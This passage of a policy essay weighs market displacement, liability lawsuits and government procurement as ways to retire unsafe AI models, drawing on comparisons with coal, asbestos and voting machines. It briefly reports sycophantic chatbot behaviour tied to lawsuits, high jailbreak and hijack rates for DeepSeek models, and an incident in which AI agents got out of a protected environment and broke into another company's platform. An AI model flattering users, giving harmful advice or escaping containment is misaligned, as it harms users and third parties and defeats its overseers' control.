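These figures are shares, and total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. Suppose a version has 10% of a market worth $1 million a week and earns $100,000 a week. A year later, it has 0.8% of a market worth $12 million a week. It has lost 92% of its share but still earns $96,000 a week.

Many models have lost most of their market share while their use stayed roughly steady. Zhang and colleagues measured the revenue of 28 frontier versions that were still on sale after a year. The median version had lost more than 90% of its share, but its revenue was only 8% lower. Developers rarely change a version's price, so steady revenue means roughly steady use.

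The harm an unsafe model causes depends on how much people use it, not on its market share. If it gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of ten thousand, more conversations put more people at risk. Growth in rival models doesn't reduce the number of people at risk if the unsafe model is used as much as before.

The 8% figure is uncertain. Under a slightly different definition of a frontier version, revenue fell by 39%. OpenRouter's revenue also grew faster than that of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the whole market had grown only as fast as those two companies, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. The 28 versions also exclude models that developers withdrew earlier, which had lost share faster. Use of an old model may therefore barely fall in its first year, or it may fall by about three quarters, but both are well short of the 96% that the headline figure might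 suggest.

### When developers switch models off

Even a model with few users stays available until its developer shuts it down. Zhang and colleagues collected the shutdown schedules of 141 dated model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The median version ran for 16 months, and company medians ranged from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. Developers announced the shutdown a median of 11 months after release.

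By then the typical version had 2.5% of its peak share and had already earned 88% of its total revenue on OpenRouter. The relatively low revenue in the last few months suggests that use of these versions fell before retirement, perhaps partly because the notice led customers to switch. Retired versions ran for a median of eight months after their share fell below a tenth of its peak.

These schedules support one part of the case for displacement. By the time a developer retires a model, most of the market has switched to other models, so the shutdown disrupts only a small part of it. The schedules also show that displacement offers little protection against a model that is dangerous from the start. Such a model would typically remain on sale for well over a year and do most of its business before the developer announced a retirement date.

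The market may be displacing models faster than it used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) found that, across 49 language models, each later year of release was associated with a roughly 23% shorter working life in science. If commercial use follows the same pattern, a mandate would shorten an unsafe model's use by less and less.

### Users missing from the data

OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who chose a marketplace because they wanted to be able to switch models, so their behaviour is a poor guide to everyone else's. The data leave out ChatGPT and other consumer apps, where the company chooses the default model. Zhang and colleagues expect old versions to disappear at least as fast in those apps, because companies usually change the default when they release a new model. Users may not have chosen to leave the old version, and some may not notice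 the change.

Large companies with negotiated contracts are missing too. They probably switch models more slowly, because they have to test a new model with their own systems before relying on it.

The data also can't include models that people run on their own machines, since no marketplace handles those requests. This use may be large. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Nobody can tell from sales data whether people are abandoning the older copies.

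### How cheap gas displaced coal

American coal is a better-documented example of a harmful product losing its market. Like leaded petrol, coal harms people who neither buy nor sell it. *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Regulations, and Other Factors* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2017) reports that production fell 37%, from 1,172 million tons in 2008 to 739 million in 2016. Many people blamed or credited environmental rules for the drop.

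In the published version of their study, Coglianese and colleagues used monthly state data and yearly records of plant closures to separate the causes of the decline. They attribute 92% of the 433 million tons of lost production (about 398 million tons) to natural gas becoming cheaper relative to coal, and 6% (about 26 million tons) to new environmental regulations.

Harrison Fell and Daniel Kaffine reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They estimated what power plants' coal use would have been in 2008 if gas had been as cheap, and wind power as plentiful, as in 2013. NC State University (2018) reports that the result was close to actual coal use in 2013, which left little for regulation to explain. Kaffine called the combination of gas and wind a "potent one-two punch", according to the Association of American Universities.

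The two studies are strong evidence that a market can shrink a harmful industry faster than regulators do. But the market did not act entirely alone, because federal tax credits and state requirements helped wind power grow. The 6% also covers only new regulations, not the pollution rules that coal plants already had to meet. And after eight years of unusually cheap gas, the country still produced 63% as much coal as before, so displacement had greatly reduced coal production but had not ended it.

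Since 2025 the federal government has kept some coal plants open. Consumers Energy planned to close its J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan that year, but the Department of Energy used emergency powers to keep it running. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out one of the orders. Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, quotes the judges' warning that the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions". On 13 November the department issued its seventh order for the plant. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the owner had by then spent more than $300 million keeping it open.

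The Department of Energy has issued similar orders in other states. Its *Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating* (2026) gives reliable supply and affordable electricity as the reasons, and its *Energy Secretary Saves Coal-Fired Generation from Going Offline in Florida* (2026) adds the cost of blackouts. Supporters of markets can fairly call the Campbell orders an example of officials choosing badly. But the orders also show a weakness in relying on displacement, because a government can stop it. An AI model with an important public customer might get the same protection.

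### What buyers reward

Power companies switched from coal to gas because gas was cheap, and the air got cleaner because gas happens to burn more cleanly. Market displacement will make AI safer in the same accidental way if newer models are safer than older ones, but the switch to gas doesn't show that they are. If they aren't, customers have to want safety enough to change models for it.

OpenRouter's sales show that customers want capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version one standard deviation more capable than another gets about fifteen times the share, other things being equal. Their analysis also accounts for price, speed and how much text a model can handle at once, but not for safety. If a model won customers because it was safer, the gain would appear in the results as an effect of its capability or its developer's general appeal. The study therefore cannot show whether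 safety affects demand.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that developers invest too little in new capability, because customers gain more from an improvement than the developer can charge for. A planner acting for society would value a small improvement 17% more than the company does. But the calculation counts only developers' profits, customers' gains and the cost of computing. It leaves out harm to anyone else, so the estimate is not enough reason to leave the race alone.

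Buyers have good reason to care about some kinds of safety. A company whose AI agent leaks passwords will want a better one. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to businesses adopting AI, so developers that can reassure customers should win sales. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, distinguishes safety for the customer from safety for the developer and the world. Competition is much more likely to reward safety when the customer is the one at risk. A business gains little from a model that would refuse to help someone else plan a cyberattack, and the attacker would prefer a model that helps.

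Customers also have trouble judging safety before they buy. Askell argues in *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems* that when buyers know much less than sellers, competition can push spending on safety below the level that is best for society. Developers advertise capability and price but may publish nothing comparable about security. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and found that the developer had reported no results of its own on whether attackers could hijack the model when it worked as an agent.

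An earlier evaluation by the same centre comes closest to direct evidence on demand. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported security problems in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and a rapid rise in their use. According to GovCon Exec, DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to be hijacked, and its models complied with 94% of malicious jailbreak requests, compared with 8% for American models. Downloads had still risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks.

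The downloads came before the evaluation, so customers had not seen its results, and these figures cannot establish that buyers don't care about safety. DeepSeek also did not clearly offer better value in return for the risk, since CAISI found an American model that performed about as well for 35% less. Customers may have wanted something the tests did not measure, such as the freedom to modify the model and run it themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee lists customisation, cost and near-frontier performance among the reasons American firms adopt Chinese models.

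The committee's other example is more damaging to the case for markets, because the buyers had been warned. In 2012 the House intelligence committee said that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE directly threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Much of the danger was to the country rather than the phone companies, so they had little reason to pay more for other equipment.

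This is why some people who favour market pressure also want a mandate in reserve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects customers, insurers and investors to encourage developers to accept outside safety checks. It recommends considering compulsory audits in case those pressures prove too weak, particularly where the harm falls on third parties. It also acknowledges that such a rule could burden developers for little benefit.

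Weekly sales data could help settle whether buyers reward safety by showing whether a model loses customers faster after a credible report of a security flaw, and whether it wins them back after a fix. This would be difficult to test on OpenRouter because a leading model there faces a comparable new rival more than once every two weeks, and an average version loses about a fifth of its revenue share in four weeks even when no such rival appears. A warning would have to drive away many customers before anyone could distinguish its effect from these other losses.

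## The case for liability

An unsafe model that keeps its customers can still become unprofitable if its developer has to compensate the people the model harms. Supporters of liability would leave the decision to retire a model with the developer, which knows what the model earns and usually knows more than a regulator about what goes wrong with it. If the developer pays for all the harm, it will drop the model once the harm costs more than the model brings in, so nobody in government has to judge whether the model is dangerous enough to ban.

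The case for liability is weakest in assuming that developers would pay for all the harm their systems cause. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares liability with safety regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. It concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while significant hazards to health or the environment usually need direct rules. AI systems cause both kinds of harm.

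### Who knows the risk and who sues

Liability works best where firms know things that a regulator doesn't. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumed that a regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do and so must set one standard for all of them. The best single standard requires the care that suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. A firm that expects to pay for its own accidents instead adjusts its precautions to its own risk. In AI, one model version might sort invoices for one customer and advise patients for another. An order to retire it would stop both uses, but a developer worried about lawsuits could cut off only the medical one.

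Sometimes the regulator knows more than the firm. Shavell extended the model to a danger that only the regulator has measured, and found that a firm takes too little care if it underestimates the danger. A start-up that builds a companion app on someone else's AI model may do this, since it hears its own customers' complaints but hasn't tested dozens of models, as a government centre has.

Injured people also have to know whom to sue. Shavell pointed out that health and environmental harm is often hard to trace to a source, or so widely spread that no victim goes to court. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent email will rarely find out which model wrote it, but a chatbot's user, or the user's family, has a record of the conversation.

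Lawsuits are expensive too. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator also has to check firms that never hurt anyone.

### When the firm cannot pay

Shavell's model gives the amount a firm should expect to pay:

expected liability = chance of harm × chance of being held liable × the smaller of harm and assets

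A firm's assets limit what it can pay in damages. Suppose a firm has $20 million in assets and a system with a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm in the next year. If the firm has a 50% chance of being held liable for that harm, it expects to pay 0.10 × 0.50 × $20 million, or $1 million. The system earns $3 million a year, so the firm keeps it, even though the expected harm is 0.10 × $100 million, or $10 million.

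| The firm's circumstances | Expected payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $1 million | Keep the system |
| Certain to be held liable | $2 million | Keep the system |
| Assets of $100 million | $5 million | Retire the system |
| Certain to be held liable, with assets of $100 million | $10 million | Retire the system |

Shavell shows that if half of all injurers escape liability, courts can restore the incentive to take care by doubling the damages. Doubling them would not help here, because a firm with $20 million cannot pay even the original $100 million. Requiring such firms to hold more assets or buy insurance would help. An insurer covering the full $100 million would have to charge about $5 million a year, and the firm would retire the system to save the premium. But the insurer would need a fair estimate of that 10%, which is hard to make for a product with little accident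 history.

The largest AI developers could pay $100 million easily. The limit matters more for small firms building on open-weight models, and for disasters too big for any company to pay for.

The legal standard also affects whether a firm retires a system. Under *negligence*, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Suppose cheap safeguards would cut the expected harm of the invented system from $10 million to $4 million a year. Under negligence, a firm that installs them owes nothing for the remaining $4 million and keeps earning $3 million. Under strict liability, a firm that is certain to be sued and able to pay would owe more than it earns, so it would retire the system. Shavell describes this as the difference between how carefully a firm does something and how much of it the firm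 does. Negligence law mostly affects how careful the firm is, while retiring a system is a decision about how much to do.

In Shavell's model, combining liability with regulation is best in most cases. Regulation alone is enough if lawsuits are very unlikely or firms have very few assets, and liability alone is best only if injurers are always sued and can always pay in full. Between those extremes, the regulator sets a minimum safety standard, and the threat of lawsuits leads riskier firms to exceed it. The standard can therefore be lower than under regulation alone. Applied to AI, this supports mandates that remove the worst systems, with liability giving developers a reason to make the rest safer.

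### What lawsuits did to asbestos

Asbestos is the best-known product that American lawsuits helped drive out of use. The fibrous mineral resists heat and fire, and at the height of demand it had about 3,000 applications, according to ATSDR's *Production, Import/Export, Use, and Disposal*. Inhaled fibres can cause cancer, often decades later. Clarence Borel, who worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969, sued its manufacturers for failing to warn him. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favour in 1973, after his death, and the ruling opened the way for hundreds of thousands of claims.

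American asbestos consumption peaked in the same year. Flanagan (2019), of the US Geological Survey, gives the peak and the 2015 low. *Asbestos*, an earlier data sheet in the same format, gives the figures for the 1990s, and *USGS 2024 Report Shows Global Asbestos Trends* gives the 2023 estimate.

| Year | Asbestos used in the United States (metric tons) |
|---|---|
| 1973 | 803,000 |
| 1994 | 27,000 |
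| 1998 | 16,000 |
| 2015 | 325 |
| 2023 | 150 |

Flanagan attributes the decline to health and liability issues, which led buyers to replace asbestos with other materials. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* lists fibreglass shingles, plastic pipe and metallic brake pads among the substitutes.

In 1989 the EPA issued a ban on most asbestos products, to take effect in stages, but a federal appeals court overturned most of it in 1991. The court ruled that the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk, and criticised it for neglecting the dangers of likely substitutes. Asbestos consumption kept falling, and by 1998 it was 98% below its peak.

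That is good evidence that a harmful product can lose nearly all its market without a general ban, but weaker evidence that lawsuits in particular can cause this. USGS's *Minerals Yearbook* (2018) dates the first federal ban on some asbestos products to 1973, and the government also tightened limits on workers' exposure. Some buyers would have stopped buying asbestos because they feared it, even if no one could sue. Newell and Rogers could report a separate estimate for the limits on leaded petrol, but Flanagan does not separate the causes of the decline in asbestos use.

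The last use proved hard to remove. Chlorine manufacturers, who use asbestos in the diaphragms of their equipment, accounted for an estimated 35% of American consumption in 2010 and all of it in 2018. The EPA banned chrysotile, the only type still imported, in March 2024, but gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to convert.

Iceland banned asbestos in 1983 and Norway in 1984, four decades before the United States banned chrysotile. But the European Union agreed on a general ban only in 1999, with a deadline of 2005, and by then American use had fallen by 98%. Lawsuits and lost demand were slower than the quickest governments, but they ended most American asbestos use before many other governments had acted.

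The asbestos lawsuits came very late for the people exposed. Manufacturers had evidence of the danger from the 1930s, and *Asbestos Profile* (Kazan-Allen, 2018) puts American consumption between 1903 and 2000 at 31.5 million tonnes. Compensation was also poor. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its claims has at times paid as little as 5% of their agreed value. Stephen Carroll and colleagues at the RAND Corporation counted at least 73 bankruptcies among asbestos defendants by 2004. They estimated that claimants kept about 42 cents of every dollar that defendants and insurers spent, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs.

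AI harms may come to light much faster than those of asbestos. A family can connect a death to a chatbot within weeks, while asbestos workers waited decades for a diagnosis. Courts still take years, and the model will probably have been off the market for some time when a verdict arrives. Lawsuits can therefore get a model retired sooner only if developers expect them and withdraw the model before they lose.

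### Europe's new rules for software

European law will soon give AI developers more reason to expect claims. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law on 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, showing that one is likely can be enough, and the developer then has to disprove it. Developers cannot exclude this liability by contract, and national governments cannot cap it.

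The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. They do not cover financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will have to compensate people the agent injures, but that the directive does not make it refund money the agent loses. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself could claim for a diagnosed psychological injury if she can show that a defect caused it, but not for the violation of privacy alone.

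The directive's rule about updates is the one most likely to push old models out of use. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but this defence does not cover defects caused by missing safety updates to software the manufacturer still controls. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which the developer of a hosted model always has. But the directive does not require anyone to issue updates.

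Suppose a company releases a model in 2027, and a year later somebody publishes a jailbreak that makes it dangerous. The company can strengthen the safeguards, switch the model off, or leave it running and risk liability claims. If only a few customers remain, stronger safeguards may cost more than the model earns, and switching it off is the cheapest way to prevent new claims.

Liability, at least in Europe, will not make developers retire models just because better ones have arrived. Under the European rule, a better product does not by itself make an older one defective, even if the same developer made both. An injured person needs other evidence that the old model fell short, such as a missing security update or a broken safety rule. The European Parliament and Council justify the rule on grounds of consumer choice and innovation. Without it, a developer might hesitate to release a safer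 model for fear of turning every older one into a legal risk.

Models that reached the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 law. That law was not written with AI in mind, and the lawmakers who replaced it acknowledged that the meaning of "product" had become uncertain. This grandfathering favours the oldest systems. A substantial modification legally turns an old product into a new one, so a developer might also avoid major changes to an old model to keep it under the old law. For hosted models this should matter for only a year or two, because most will be retired anyway. Open-weight models could benefit for much longer.

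The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model for free would therefore usually escape liability, but a company that builds it into a product for sale would not. That liability gives businesses a reason to stop using unsafe open-weight models even where nobody can recall the copies.

Not every country is ready for the new product liability rules. As of 4 December 2026, the Austrian government had not yet put its bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded its return, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). *Is Europe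 Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) points out that recent incidents happened during testing. This is an argument for new rules, because product liability may not cover a model that is not yet on the market.

### GPT-4o and Character.AI

American courts are already hearing claims that chatbots harmed their users. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, was among the first defendants. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and other families followed. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. It did so and kept the service running for adults. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the cases, including Garcia's. No jury decided whether the product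 was defective.

The suits against OpenAI concern one model, GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic (too ready to flatter users and agree with them). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT three months later.

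OpenAI's final removal of GPT-4o fits ordinary market displacement, even though it followed the lawsuits. OpenAI had tried to drop the model before any of these families sued, replacing it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nineteen days before the Raine suit. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers when they objected. It had also reversed a sycophantic update to the model that April, within days of releasing it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o for good, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and it removed several other old models at the same time.

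OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o early. Successive versions of the model were in ChatGPT for 21 months from May 2024, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a dated OpenAI version typically lasts 18 months. The lawsuits may still have made OpenAI less willing to keep it longer. Internal documents could show this if the plaintiffs obtain them.

The evidence that legal pressure mattered is stronger in Character.AI's case, because the company turned away teenagers who wanted to keep using its product. But lawsuits were only part of that pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, California had passed a law on them in October, and two US senators had proposed banning them for minors the day before Character.AI announced its change. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. To separate these influences, researchers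 would need to compare Character.AI with similar companies that faced the same regulators but no lawsuits.

The Raine case and the seven later suits against OpenAI are ongoing, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records harm by technology companies. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight more suits by state attorneys general and five more by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that also worked on the November 2025 suits, filed three of the private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

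Harm to a user will usually be easier to attribute to a developer than harm to an outsider. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that the chatbot drew up a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to come off the medication that was keeping her alive. If the conversation shows this, the link between the advice and her death is fairly direct. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the victims were outsiders, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

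### Proposals in the United States

Some plaintiffs want more than compensation. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups, seeks a California court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint follows an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents got out of a protected environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's platform. Such an order would govern the companies' conduct, so it would avoid the problem of a defendant that cannot pay. It would also work much like a mandate, and a judge would have the same difficulty as a regulator in deciding which systems are too dangerous.

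Members of Congress have proposed clearer liability rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. It was not law as of 4 December 2026, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports.

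Liability works better for attacks by AI agents than for many other AI harms. A company whose systems an agent has broken into has lawyers and a measurable loss, and it can often trace the attack to a developer with the money to pay damages. The developer also controls the agent and can switch it off. If such claims succeed, developers will have a financial reason to retire an agent after its first serious break-in, before a regulator has finished investigating.

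## The case for procurement

Governments are also customers, so an agency can drop an unsafe system without regulating anyone else or waiting for someone to be injured. Officials know more as buyers than they usually do as regulators, because they can see what their own staff use a system for and test it on that work before paying. If they get a condition wrong in one contract, they can change it in the next.

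A government that stops buying unsafe AI systems directly ends only its own use of them. The larger case for procurement is that, to keep the government's business, suppliers will change what they sell to everyone.

### When a buyer's conditions spread

The Energy Star label is a well-known example. The EPA introduced it in 1992 for computers that switch to a low-power mode when idle. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies, together the largest computer buyer in the world, to choose qualifying machines. The feature was cheap and private customers had no reason to avoid it, so manufacturers put it in the models they sold to everyone. Some manufacturers had signed up for the label before the order, so government purchases were only part of the reason the feature spread.

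Whether a procurement condition spreads to private customers depends on the supplier's alternatives. Suppose an agency's contract earns an AI company $10 million a year in profit, and the agency asks for a safeguard that would drive away private customers worth $2 million. The company could keep a second version without the safeguard for its private customers, but testing and supporting it would cost $3 million. Adding the safeguard for everyone is cheaper, so the company does that. If the second version cost only $500,000, the company would keep both, and its private customers would notice no change. If the second version still cost $3 million but the contract earned only $1 million, the company would do better to give up the contract.

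The second version is fairly cheap to make because the product is software. Since March 2025, Anthropic has supplied national security agencies with separate models called Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection that ordinary customers' terms did not. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic arranged suitable access for the agency without changing the product for everyone.

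Procurement conditions have more influence when many agencies impose the same ones. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a standard contract clause for AI in autumn 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who had commented on the proposal were relieved to see the clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

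### How Congress paid for new voting machines

Procurement has removed an unsafe technology from use before. In the 2000 presidential election, about half of American voters used punch cards or mechanical lever machines. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, after weeks of argument over cards that voters had not punched cleanly. Researchers at Caltech and MIT estimated that between 1.5 million and 2 million votes were lost nationwide because of faulty equipment and confusing ballots.

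Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002. It offered states up to $4,000 for each precinct that had used punch-card or lever machines in 2000, if they replaced the machines by the November 2004 election. States could get a waiver until 2006, and Congress later extended that deadline twice, eventually to the first federal election after 1 November 2010. A state that took the money and missed the deadline had to repay a share of it. Thirty states accepted a total of about $300 million. The act also set minimum standards for all machines used in federal elections from 2006, so it combined a purchase with a mandate.

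Researchers measure lost votes with the *residual vote rate*, the percentage of ballots that record no valid vote for the top office. The rate includes ballots from people who deliberately skipped the contest, so changes in it are more informative than its level. Charles Stewart, a political scientist at MIT, found that the rate for president fell from 1.9% in 2000 to 1.1% in 2004. On roughly 124 million ballots, that drop of 0.8 percentage points is about a million votes. Stewart credited better election administration as well as new machines, but places that gave up punch cards improved the most.

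Many of the replacements were unsafe in a different way. Many counties bought touchscreen machines that kept no paper record of each vote, which made a proper recount impossible. In 2003 computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities examined leaked source code from Diebold, a leading manufacturer, and found that a voter with a homemade smart card could vote repeatedly. In 2006 a Princeton team showed that someone who had a minute alone with a Diebold machine could install software that changed votes and spread to other machines. California's secretary of state commissioned tests of three manufacturers' systems in 2007. The testers defeated the security of all three, and she sharply restricted the use of touchscreens.

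In 2006, about 18,000 touchscreen ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote in a congressional race decided by 369 votes, so the failure may have changed the result. The most likely cause was a confusing screen layout, but officials had no paper ballots to check. The next year, Florida passed a law that moved most voters to paper ballots read by optical scanners, so some counties replaced their equipment twice within a few years.

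The Caltech and MIT researchers had found in 2001 that scanners were the safer purchase. Between 1988 and 2000, electronic machines had a residual vote rate of 2.3% in presidential elections, compared with 2.5% for punch cards and 1.5% for scanned paper ballots. Congress paid states to replace particular machines and let them choose among several kinds of replacement. It also required an accessible machine in every polling place, which for many counties meant a touchscreen. The new federal agency responsible for voting system guidelines did not adopt its first set until December 2005, after many counties had bought their equipment.

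The order of events seems to have caused much of the trouble. Agencies replacing an unsafe AI system could avoid the same trouble by testing the new system before setting a date to remove the old one.

Payment did not guarantee speed either. New York took the money, missed the deadline, and kept its lever machines until 2010, four years after the Justice Department sued the state. The act still removed nearly all the old machines eventually, because only public bodies buy voting machines, whereas AI companies have many other customers.

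### When agencies must stop using AI

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued rules for the government's own use of AI in a memorandum known as M-25-21. The rules cover "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, lists decisions about civil rights, privacy, access to housing, credit or employment, and health and safety among the examples. A system that recommends refusing someone a benefit would normally qualify, but one that edits meeting minutes would not. The Biden administration had separate categories for uses affecting rights and uses affecting safety, as Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains.

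Before a high-impact use begins, the agency must test the system and assess its likely effects. Afterwards it must monitor the system's performance, train its operators, and maintain suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal, and the agency should seek feedback from users and the public. The rules also covered systems already in use, and agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards for them.

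If a high-impact system performs badly, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it meets the rules. If the agency can't reduce the risk properly, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires it to "cease the use of the AI." The duty applies to the particular use, so an agency might have to stop using a chatbot to screen benefit claims while its lawyers keep using the same model version to search documents.

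OMB also applied the safeguards to purchasing. A companion memorandum requires contracts to let agencies keep checking a system's performance and risks, and to meet the requirements for high-impact uses, as Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains. Without such terms, an agency could be responsible for monitoring a system that its supplier would not let it examine.

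An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular use if the safeguard would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and make it public, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, where a mistake could be especially serious.

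Agencies also decide which of their uses are high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. Employment is one of the areas the category was meant to protect, so the advice depends on assuming the AI contributes too little to determine who gets the job. That may be true of a tool that checks for missing forms, but it is harder to accept for one that ranks candidates.

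Safeguards also need staff. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If a high-impact use does lack human oversight, the rules require the department to fix it, obtain a waiver or stop. Stopping may be the least attractive option for a department that adopted AI because it was short of people.

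Documented cases of an agency ending an AI use because it lacked the safeguards are hard to find. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report each high-impact use individually. But a use may end because its contract ran out or staff preferred something else, so a count of retired systems would not measure the effect of the rules. Measuring that effect would require agencies to publish their reason for each retirement.

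### A deadline for unsupported devices

The government has a much firmer rule for some of its old network equipment. On 5 February 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian agencies to remove routers, firewalls and other "edge devices" that their makers no longer support. These devices connect an agency's network to the internet, and any flaw discovered after the manufacturer stops issuing security updates stays unfixed. The same day, the FBI, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that state-backed hackers use such devices to enter networks, stay there and steal data.

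Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out most of the timetable:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Install a supported version of the software where one exists, unless this would disrupt critical work |
| May 2026 | Give CISA an inventory of devices on its end-of-support list |
| February 2027 | Remove devices whose support had already ended, and replace them with supported ones |
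| August 2027 | Remove the other unsupported devices they have identified |
| February 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding devices as they approach the end of support |

The directive also reaches some private companies. It applies to network equipment that contractors manage and to services they host for an agency, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* explains. A hosting company could replace only the devices that handle government work, but may find it easier to replace all its devices.

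CISA moves faster when it knows that attackers are already getting in. Its September 2025 emergency directive, *ED 25-03*, required agencies to check their Cisco firewalls for signs of a break-in and gave them only days to disconnect any firewalls that had reached the end of support. The longer 2026 timetable gives agencies time to find out what they own and pay for replacements.

This is the closest existing rule to one for retiring old AI models. It avoids the problem of measuring danger, because officials only have to check whether the manufacturer still supports the product. The test is less accurate, since an unsupported device may do little harm where it is, and a supported one may have a serious flaw.

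Hosted AI models don't need such a rule, but some agencies run models inside their own secure systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has installed it, and that improving it means replacing it with a newly trained model. An agency could therefore keep using a copy for years after its developer stopped studying its flaws. A directive modelled on CISA's would make agencies list those copies and replace them by a set date.

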